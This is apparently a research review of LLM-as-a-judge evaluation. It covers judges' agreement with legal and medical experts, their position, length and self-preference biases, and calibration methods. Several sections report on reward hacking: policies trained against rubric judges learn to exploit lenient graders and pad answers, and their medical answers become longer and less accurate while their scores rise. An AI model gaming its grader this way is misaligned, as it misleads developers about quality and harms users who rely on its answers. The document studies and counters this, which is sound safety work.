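Nagl and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025. It compares the judge with each reviewer in turn, checking whether the judge's marks are as close to the other reviewers' marks as that reviewer's are, with a small allowance in the judge's favour. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the reviewers. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each succeeded against three of the five reviewers, and four other judges failed. With so few reviewers, one more loss would have made either judge fail, and the 95 percent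 interval for GPT-5.4-mini's success rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95.

The judges did worse on work written by models. In a version of the test that used marks from the lawyers who had set the tasks, GPT-5.4-mini beat or matched three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions and none on model-written ones. Success rates dropped for all six judges, so the problem is unlikely to be one judge's bias toward its own family of models. One possible reason is that fluent writing can hide a missing step in the argument. The sample is small, but the result matters because LLM judges mostly grade the output of other models. A judge validated on student essays still needs a separate test on model-written answers.

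*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme failure from Poland. Three models took the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, and each had to write a legal judgment. The official committee gave them 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100, where 50 was the pass mark, and found fundamental errors that would have disqualified all three. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave the same work 88, 90 and 85, even though it had the committee's criteria and, Nagl notes, the correct legal analysis.

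The largest gap was on the use of legal provisions, where GPT-4o gave each judgment 28 out of 30 and the committee gave each zero. The committee had found citations of nonexistent articles and real provisions applied to the wrong issues. On language, GPT-4o and the committee differed by only one point for the two stronger models. Good legal style may have raised GPT-4o's marks for legal substance. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges often confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance.

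These failures show that official criteria and a fixed points scheme give no protection if the judge misreads the work, though three pieces of work and one old judge can't show how common such failures are now. A stricter fixed procedure might have helped with part of the problem. A program that looked up every cited article would have detected that some don't exist, but not that a real article was applied to the wrong issue.

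### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues tested for it by swapping the order of the answers. They found severe bias in two judges in commercial use, even though both almost always gave the same verdict when the same comparison was repeated. A developer can reduce the effect by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins twice. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first answer produces only ties, which are harmless but not useful.

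Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content deserves. Norman and colleagues found very little of it in their 21 judges, but they tested only one set of instructions for comparing answers.

Experts, including the lawyers in JudgmentBench, are also sensitive to length. In Feng and colleagues' study, doctors preferred Claude's answers on accuracy by 7.1 points when those answers were longer than the rival's, but preferred the rival's by 20.9 points when Claude's were shorter. According to Nagl, law exam grades also rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon.

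A bias shared with the experts can make an AI judge look better in agreement studies. If both favour long answers, for example, they will agree more often. Feng and colleagues found that AI judges and doctors agreed most closely on completeness, where both tended to prefer longer answers. Length may be a reasonable sign of completeness, but agreement alone can't show whether either group checked what the extra text said.

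A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own model's answers above other models' answers by a wider margin than people or other judges do. Researchers make this comparison because the judge's own answers may deserve a high mark. Feng and colleagues found a strong effect in GPT-5.5, but Mukherjee and colleagues found no detectable effect in two other models that each wrote and judged health advice. The bias evidently depends on the model and the task.

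A judge can prefer its own answers without recognizing them as its own. A model that wrongly treats a dose as safe will recommend that dose when writing and mark it accurate when grading. This would fit GPT-5.5's strong preference for its own answers on accuracy and explain why hiding the systems' names did not prevent it. A judge from another company may make the same error. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data on health advice, the three pairs of judges with the most similar scores each combined judges from two different companies, so using judges from several companies does not guarantee independent opinions.

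### Rewriting disputed criteria or dropping them

When AI judges disagree, developers can try to fix the rubric. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the disputed clauses. On news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the five judges rose by 0.069, while Kendall's tau between the judges' average scores and the experts' marks changed by −0.007, with a 95 percent interval from −0.037 to 0.021. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect on alpha, so the increase depended on choosing the disputed ones. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

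*CalibratedRubric* drops the disputed criteria, which brought the judges closer to human marks on the legal tasks from JudgmentBench. But it also chooses what to change without using human marks, relying only on how consistently at least three judges agree on each criterion.

These results are compatible because dropping criteria changes which marks count, while rewriting changes how judges read the criteria. Suppose judges match experts 90 percent of the time on a rubric's 70 clear criteria and 60 percent of the time on its 30 unclear ones. Overall agreement is 81 percent. Dropping the unclear criteria raises it to 90 percent without changing any verdicts. Rewriting them may lead all the judges to read them the same way, but if their verdicts on those criteria still match the experts' only 60 percent of the time, overall agreement stays at 81 percent.

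Han and Kim's procedure could easily have had that effect. The model that rewrote the clauses had the judges' reasons but no expert marks. Where possible, it added examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed. The rewrites could therefore have moved the judges towards the reading that most of them already applied. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't show that rewriting would have failed on the legal rubrics.

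Dropping the criteria that judges disagree on improves agreement but can leave parts of an answer ungraded, such as whether an answer on bicarbonate explains the danger of rapid correction. Filtering also keeps any criterion that all the judges misread in the same way. Before filtering, the judges passed 56 to 63 percent of the criteria in JudgmentBench, while the human graders passed 47 percent, and filtering did not fully remove this leniency. A developer could instead send the criteria that judges disagree on to experts, so that those parts of the answer are still reviewed.

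### When experts disagree

The doctors in Feng and colleagues' study often disagreed about the same pair of answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa with partial credit for near misses, was 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on ease of verification. Low agreement can come from noise, an unclear standard or a real difference in values. The figures alone don't show which of these caused the disagreement, and each calls for a different response.

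Noise is variation that an expert would not defend, such as a stricter mark at the end of a long day. One way to detect it is to give experts the same work again after they have forgotten it. If noise is the cause, averaging several experts helps. When a single expert's marks have a reliability of r, the average of k experts has

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nagl and colleagues report a reliability of 0.63 for a single reviewer in BenGER and 0.84 for the average of three, which matches the Spearman-Brown formula's prediction. But the formula treats every disagreement as error. If two reviewers hold one view of the law and a third holds another, their average score may be very repeatable and still represent a view that none of them holds.

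Experts agree much more when the grading standard is explicit. Nagl describes a study of the Thai bar exam in which three examiners had an alpha of 0.36 overall but 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit. Unclear wording may also explain the doctors' kappa of 0.09, because "easier to verify" could mean that an answer has more references, better ones, or fewer claims to check. The remedy is to ask the experts what they meant and write it down. Having a language model clarify the wording without them risks producing the kind of agreement that Han and Kim found.

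Experts sometimes disagree even when they understand the standard and have graded carefully. On questions that the Thai regulation did not address, 22 of 26 LLM judges scored in or near the range that most examiners favoured. None reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible. An agreement study that used the majority view as its answer key would count this as a success, and a panel of such judges would report a consensus on questions that the profession still disputes.

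Under German examination law, an examiner may not mark a defensible, well-argued solution wrong just because it differs from the model answer, and courts can check whether this has happened. BenGER's AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers most about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the reference solution. An AI judge that follows the reference too closely can therefore penalize answers that the law protects.

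Even large groups of experts can reach opposite conclusions. Feng and colleagues contrast their findings with a June 2026 study by Vishwanath and colleagues, in which general models did better than OpenEvidence and other specialized tools on several clinical qualities. In that study, 12 doctors from one institution scored each answer separately against a standard rubric, and the questions came from an organization's ChatGPT system rather than from OpenEvidence. The questions, doctors and method all differed between the two studies, so nobody can yet say which difference reversed the result. An AI grader that closely matched one group of doctors would have disagreed with the other.

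More grading can't settle a difference in values. One doctor may want every answer about bicarbonate to list the risks, while another may think a busy colleague needs only the dose and one warning. A developer can report how much the experts' marks vary, or choose one standard and say who chose it and why. An LLM judge can then apply the chosen standard and should be tested against experts who accept it, but its agreement with them isn't evidence that the standard was the right choice.

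## Experiments that train a model against its grader

Training a policy against a grader tests the grader harder than an agreement study does, because an agreement study uses only answers that already exist. During training, the policy keeps writing new answers and moves towards whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not it is good. Suppose an LLM judge wrongly passes any answer that opens with a tidy summary, and one ordinary answer in a hundred opens this way. The flaw lowers the judge's agreement with experts by at most one percentage point, so an agreement study would hardly detect it. If the policy then learns to open every answer with a summary, the judge may be wrong about all of them.

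Most of the experiments below use a training algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which can make even a tiny flaw matter. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm turns each score into an advantage:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If 15 of 16 answers score 0.50 and one scores 0.51 because of its opening summary, that answer's advantage is about 3.9. A score of 0.90 would give it the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the lead. Real answers also differ in quality, which weakens the effect. But over hundreds of training steps, random scoring errors mostly cancel out, while an error that always favours the same feature accumulates.

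### Reward models that peaked and declined

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this failure in reward models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters as the true standard. They trained the policy against a second reward model, which had learned from the gold model's preferences. The policy's gold score rose at first and then fell, while its score from the second model kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which raising the grader's score lowers true quality, and calls it an extreme form of Goodhart's law, which holds that optimizing for a measure makes the measure less useful.

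A simple formula fits the rise and fall:

gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the distance the policy has moved from its starting point, calculated as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. The gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. If α is 2 and β is 1, the reward peaks at a distance of 2.7 and the whole gain is gone by 7.4. A better reward model moves the peak further out but doesn't remove it.

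The problem persists even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preferences, using GPT-4's verdicts as the standard of quality. The same formula fitted the results. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. Both studies used a model as the true standard, so the curves show a policy drifting away from a model's preferences rather than from people's.

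### What rubric rewards have gained

A rubric looks harder to game than a reward model because anyone can read what it rewards. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, either on rubric rewards or on marks from 1 to 10 given by an LLM judge. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31 percent higher in relative terms than the one trained on the judge's marks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7 percent higher.

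GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards in training and also marked the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may reflect GPT-4o-mini's scoring biases. The smaller gain, on multiple-choice questions, is more convincing because those questions have an answer key. In the best-performing method, the judge read the rubric and gave a single overall mark, so the result is better evidence for giving a judge written criteria than for adding up marks by formula.

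Much of the benefit came from the reference answers behind the rubrics. In a further test, which also used HealthBench questions for training, the policy scored 23.9 percent when its judge had no help, 31.7 percent when the judge saw a reference answer, and 35.9 percent when the judge had a rubric written from that answer. Showing the judge the reference answer alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement seen with the rubric.

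*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared training with checklists to training with two leading reward models and with the same LLM judge without a checklist. A language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. The judge, helped by small programs for details such as counting commas, scored pairs of answers against the checklist, and training favoured the higher-scoring answer in each pair. Checklists were the only reward that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which tests detailed instructions, checklists raised the model's score from 78.1 to 84.1 percent. The better reward model raised it to 83.5, and the judge without a checklist lowered it to 76.1.

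LLM judges do most of the scoring on four of the five benchmarks, and on one of those, AlpacaEval, a reward model beat the checklists by a wide margin. The experiment was also a mild test of resistance to reward hacking, because the pairs of answers came from the model before training, so the policy had no chance to find new ways to exploit the judge. Even so, early versions sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues dealt with this by adding to every checklist a maximum-weight requirement that the answer address the request directly.

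*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these studies in which human experts compared the results. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, and a frozen copy of the same model graded the plans against rubrics extracted from published papers. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. In a study that took 225 hours, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70 percent of research goals. For medical papers and recent preprints, a jury of LLMs using rubrics found relative gains of 12 to 22 percent.

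Plans grew much longer in early runs, so Goel and colleagues penalized plans that exceeded a strict length limit. The experts' verdict is good evidence that rubric training can produce real improvement, even with a modest model as the judge. But the experts compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so their verdict can't show that rubrics worked better than another reward would have.

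### Judges that pass criteria the answer misses

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge misreads an answer or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to measure these two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and on science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

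Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly passed criteria

If the judge newly passes criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects the one worth 3, the rate is 3 points out of 10, or 30 percent. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. By the end, most of the policy's new credit was for criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. With the weak judge, the rate rose about as much for policies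 two and four times as large.

This would have been hard to predict from an agreement study. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical experts' pass and fail labels, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to identifying passes and failures. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, a difference of only about 4 points.

The same comparison shows that the panel isn't necessarily right when it disagrees with the strong judge, because the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, hardly better than the strong judge. HealthBench provides a partly independent check, using physicians' rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the policy reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The weak judge's own scores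 kept rising to the end of training or very near it, so they didn't show that training had gone on too long.

The judges' 53,447 mistakes fell into three groups. In 36 percent, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a compound criterion, as the lenient judge did with the bicarbonate answer. In 35 percent, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29 percent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so splitting compound criteria might help with either judge.

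Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a way to decide when to stop without them. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Within each run, this signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of that score's peak. However, it measures only progress towards the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a poor rubric.

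### Rubrics that leave out what matters

To look for that problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with answers from the original model. A panel of three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed.

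| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics gave too much weight to including things. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Only 8.6 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good one should mention. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

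This evidence is correlational, because nobody retrained the policy after changing the balance of the rubrics. Length, false claims and criteria met all grew during training, but something else could have caused all three to grow. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01). The trained model may therefore have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

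This affects how to read the judges' ratings. The judges without the rubric were still told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions favour the original model's short answers. They are sensible for medical advice, because one false claim among thirty true ones can harm a patient, but they are still a standard that somebody chose. The training judge had never applied that standard, so the policy was not trained to meet it.

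### Why easy criteria crowd out important ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal and tests a different explanation, that adding up the marks causes it. The main model trained was Qwen3-4B, another small open model. Coverage was its score on HealthBench's own rubric for each case. Appropriateness was its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used. An appropriate answer might state an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. After training on medical rubrics, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

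The LLM judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced both scores. In a separate test, its agreement with physicians' labels was 0.62 on a version of F1, close to the average physician's 0.65, so it is a reasonable but imprecise substitute for a physician.

A weighted sum gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. If a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water carry the same weight, the policy gains as much from the reminder, which it can add to any answer. Researchers can check what the grader rewards before training by editing answers and measuring how the reward changes. On a 100-point scale, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the answer's key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the effect of a harmless paraphrase (1.1). Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward.

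The damage depended on the subject. Two LLM judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
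| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly in dialogue. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro favored the trained model and GPT-5.6-luna ruled against it. The science answers had become more complete but also more repetitive, and the two judges evidently weighed those changes differently. Rubric training therefore doesn't always make answers worse, and on some subjects the verdict depends on which judge is used.

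### Remedies

The most direct precaution is to keep the policy close to its starting point, by stopping training early or penalizing movement away from it. In the clinical experiment, a strong penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, so the policy had learned little. Training would have to stop very early, since appropriateness fell by about 20 points in the first 50 of 300 steps.

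In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made the target less predictable by removing a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. They scored all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were still comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is removed, but an answer that is better in many ways scores well under almost any selection.

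They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked progress on other benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. When no criteria were dropped, the largest model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72 percent. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from Sonnet late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. The smallest model gained nothing in medicine from dropping about half the criteria, but it gained 1.7 points from dropping about 30 percent.

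Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

Dropout works less well when a rubric has redundant criteria. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, dropout removes both only 25 percent of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises that to 50 percent, and this version improved the results further at every model size. However, the stronger judge also used rubrics, so the experiment mainly shows better protection against a judge's misreadings and provides less evidence about faults that no criterion covers.

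Developers can also look for such omissions before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, if the rubric only requires the capital of France, the answer could name Paris but place France in Asia. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric so that the bad answer no longer gets full marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

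The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When a model described possible defects without writing the bad answers, the figure was 71.7 percent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three policies and scored each on five measures, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases. They kept their lead when the scoring corrected for length and formatting, which suggests less reward hacking. But the researchers didn't track exploitation during training, and a repair can close only the loopholes that the attacking model finds.

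*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* updates rubrics during training because a policy may discover new loopholes as it changes. This resembles the contest between tax authorities and accountants that Porter describes, except that a developer can revise the rubric within hours. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing whether such updates can correct incomplete rubrics, but did not test this themselves. Updating also makes oversight harder because scores from different stages of training no longer measure the same thing, so the developer still needs a fixed test to show whether the policy has improved.

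*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes the last remedy, which is to group criteria and give credit only when an answer meets every criterion in a group. The value of meeting one criterion then depends on the others. If a group requires both the right dose and a warning, and a policy gets the dose right only 20 percent of the time, adding the warning earns the group's credit at most 20 percent of the time. The full method also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause naming something that voids the credit, such as delaying urgent care.

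| Reward used to train the clinical policy | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, maximum length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given more weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion on appropriateness added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
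| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, one criterion on appropriateness added | 43.1 | 35.3 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Shorter answers and different weights hardly helped, but grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed only how the marks were combined. It doesn't refute Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, though. Adding one missing criterion to the weighted sum gained 8.2 points, rewriting the groups gained 10.8, and doing both gained 17.1, so the missing criterion and the summing of marks seem to be largely separate problems. The added criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' test, so some of its benefit may come from training the model for that test.

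No version returned to the untrained model's 54.1, partly because credit still adds up across groups and the policy can still gain by writing more. The untrained model also had an easier task, since its short, cautious answers met fewer of each case's requirements.

Imitation did better on both measures. A model trained to copy answers that had each scored best of six on the rubric reached 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same coverage as the rewritten groups. It also lost 5 to 6 points on tests of medical and scientific knowledge. Its advantage may come from the model that wrote those answers, but the result suggests that using a rubric once to select good answers is safer than optimizing a policy against it for hundreds of steps.

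### Would a holistic reward hold up better?

Judges without a rubric detected damage that judges with one had missed, but they seemed reliable partly because no policy had trained against them. They are language models too, and if their overall verdicts became the reward, a policy could learn to produce whatever raises their scores, including the length and fluency that influence judges in agreement studies.

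The closest test is the last row of the table, where the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score. This removes the fixed weight on each criterion, but the model still has an incentive to please the judge. Using a single score avoided much of the harm from the weighted sum, but appropriateness still ended 17 points below the untrained model's. With a policy twice as large, the overall score reached 47.6, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum and 62.5 without training. In science, the single-score method recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with an average of 7.5 for the rewritten groups.

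Holistic rewards without a rubric have a weaker record. Gao and colleagues' reward models gave overall scores, and the policies trained on them overoptimized those scores. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a judge with neither a rubric nor a reference answer produced a worse policy than a judge with a rubric, though the final test also used a rubric. An overall score also gives researchers less to investigate when something goes wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort more than 53,000 false passes by type because each one belonged to a written criterion.

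Fixed criteria can also expose reward hacking, as the physicians' list did when it revealed the fall in appropriateness. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges found the problem without a rubric for each question. Neither check had supplied the reward, so keeping a check out of training seems to matter more than whether it follows rules or relies on judgment.

A fairer comparison would train two copies of the same model with the same judge, one on rubric scores and the other on overall verdicts, and then ask experts to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. None of these experiments did this. Goel and colleagues came closest to the expert comparison, and their experts needed 225 hours to compare one trained model with the same model before training.

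## Studies of judges calibrated against experts

Few developers can afford to run expert comparisons like those in Goel and colleagues' study often, so several groups have looked for ways to grade more answers with limited expert time. In most of these methods, experts set the standard on a limited number of cases, and a fixed procedure then applies it to as many answers as the developer likes.

### From interviews to an automated judge

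In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe the whole process of calibrating an automated judge against experts. They did the work at Forum AI, which builds such judges, and their first subject is how chatbots report the news.

The studies begin with interviews in which senior people from fields such as intelligence, journalism and law read AI answers and explain what they notice, what they compare it with, and what would change their minds. A small in-house group turns the transcripts into written standards, each with a rating scale and space for a reason, and revises them until outside experts can apply them consistently.

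Other experts, most of whom did not help write the standards, use the standards to label a set of AI answers. They work without seeing one another's labels, and a senior expert settles disagreements. If the experts disagree because reasonable people hold different views, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary.

Engineers then tune an LLM judge to reproduce these labels. Each round targets the standards on which the judge and the experts agree least, and a person reviews every round. Tuning stops when the judge agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, or when it no longer improves. Nobody may change the standards at this stage, so the judge has to change to match the experts. Han and Kim, by contrast, rewrote disputed criteria without using expert marks.

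Ordinary code handles every step that needs no judgment. To grade an answer's sources, the LLM judge sorts them into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets. A formula from the expert panel then scores the answer from 0 to 100. This is close to the division of labour that Meehl's evidence supports.

Grading neutrality requires a flowchart because what counts as neutral depends on what the user asked for. The judge first classifies the request and then applies the rules for that type. If the user asked for the case for one side, an answer that argues for that side can pass, and a refusal to do so fails.

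### How closely the judge matches the experts

Two experts labelled each test set, which the engineers had not used for tuning. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between the two experts, and the judge's F1 against their settled labels. F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of each kind of case that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

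| Task | Alpha between two experts | F1 of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns are on different scales because F1, unlike alpha, doesn't correct for chance, so an F1 of 0.97 beside an alpha of 0.69 doesn't mean that the judge recognizes state-controlled outlets better than the experts do. The F1 figures also give more weight to common labels. When all six types of source count equally, the judge's F1 falls from 0.81 to 0.75. On political lean, the experts' agreement fell below the minimum alpha of 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues had set.

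They also had two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, build judges of source quality from a short description of the task, without any expert labels. The calibrated judge had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts at detecting bad sources, compared with 0.03 for Claude Code's judge and 0.30 for Codex's. Capable models evidently don't reach these experts' standards without help. But the calibrated judge had written standards, expert labels and repeated tuning, while each agent had one round of revision, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of help mattered most.

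The calibrated judge did much worse on whole answers. Its overall sourcing scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the experts' scores, which was still higher than the other two judges' 0.14 and 0.16. One possible reason is that most answers cite a similar mix of sources, so their average scores are close together and small errors change their order. These results suggest that the judge is more useful for finding bad sources than for ranking answers by their sourcing.

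The evidence comes from a few raters in one subject area, and Goldfarb and colleagues have not yet reported results for factual accuracy. They acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have set a different standard, and that giving each case a single label hides real disagreement. They cite Kahneman and Klein's conditions to support expert judgment, but an expert who wrongly calls an answer neutral will rarely learn of the mistake from later events.

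They also argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products. The same objection applies to an organization that tests the judges it builds. Forum AI publishes its standards and validation methods, but outsiders can't repeat the test because Forum AI keeps the questions secret to prevent developers from training models to answer them.

### Correcting for a judge's known errors

A judge that makes mistakes can still give an accurate overall figure if its error rates are known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

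true pass rate = (reported pass rate + share of bad outputs rejected − 1) ÷ (share of good outputs passed + share of bad outputs rejected − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 65 percent of a model's outputs. On cases that experts have labelled, it passes 95 percent of the good ones and rejects 70 percent of the bad ones. The share of outputs that are actually good is (0.65 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or about 54 percent. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 538 are good and 462 are bad. The judge passes about 512 of the good ones and 138 of the bad ones, for a total of 650, or 65 percent.

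The correction doesn't identify the 138 bad outputs that passed, so it can fix a benchmark score but not the reward for a single answer during training.

An uncorrected judge also distorts comparisons between models. The two shares add up to 1.65, so under the formula, a judge that makes errors at the same rates on two models shrinks the difference between their pass rates to 65 percent of its real size. A real gain of 10 points is measured as 6.5 points. This judge also overstates the pass rate of any model whose true rate is below about 86 percent and understates it for models above that rate.

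Now suppose the judge rejects only 50 percent of bad outputs. It still passes 512 good ones but now passes 231 bad ones, so the reported rate rises to about 74 percent with no change in quality. A developer who kept the old rejection rate of 70 percent in the formula would get a corrected rate of 68 percent and conclude that the model had improved by 14 points.

This could happen when a company updates the model behind its judge. It could also happen when only the graded models change, as the results from BenGER and from Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge suggest. Developers therefore need to repeat the calibration with new expert labels whenever the judge or the models it grades change. The formula accounts for a change in the proportion of good outputs, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

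The number of labelled cases also limits the precision of the result. If experts had labelled 100 good and 100 bad outputs, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95 percent interval of roughly 46 to 61 percent in the first example, however many outputs the judge had graded. They suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten cases of each kind, and then labelling more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty, which here would be the bad outputs.

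### Using a corrected judge to approve a model

For a decision about release, it may be enough to know that a model's failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit on true failures into a limit on the judge's rejections. If the limit is 10 percent, the judge in the first example would reject this share of the outputs of a model exactly at the limit:

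0.70 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.115

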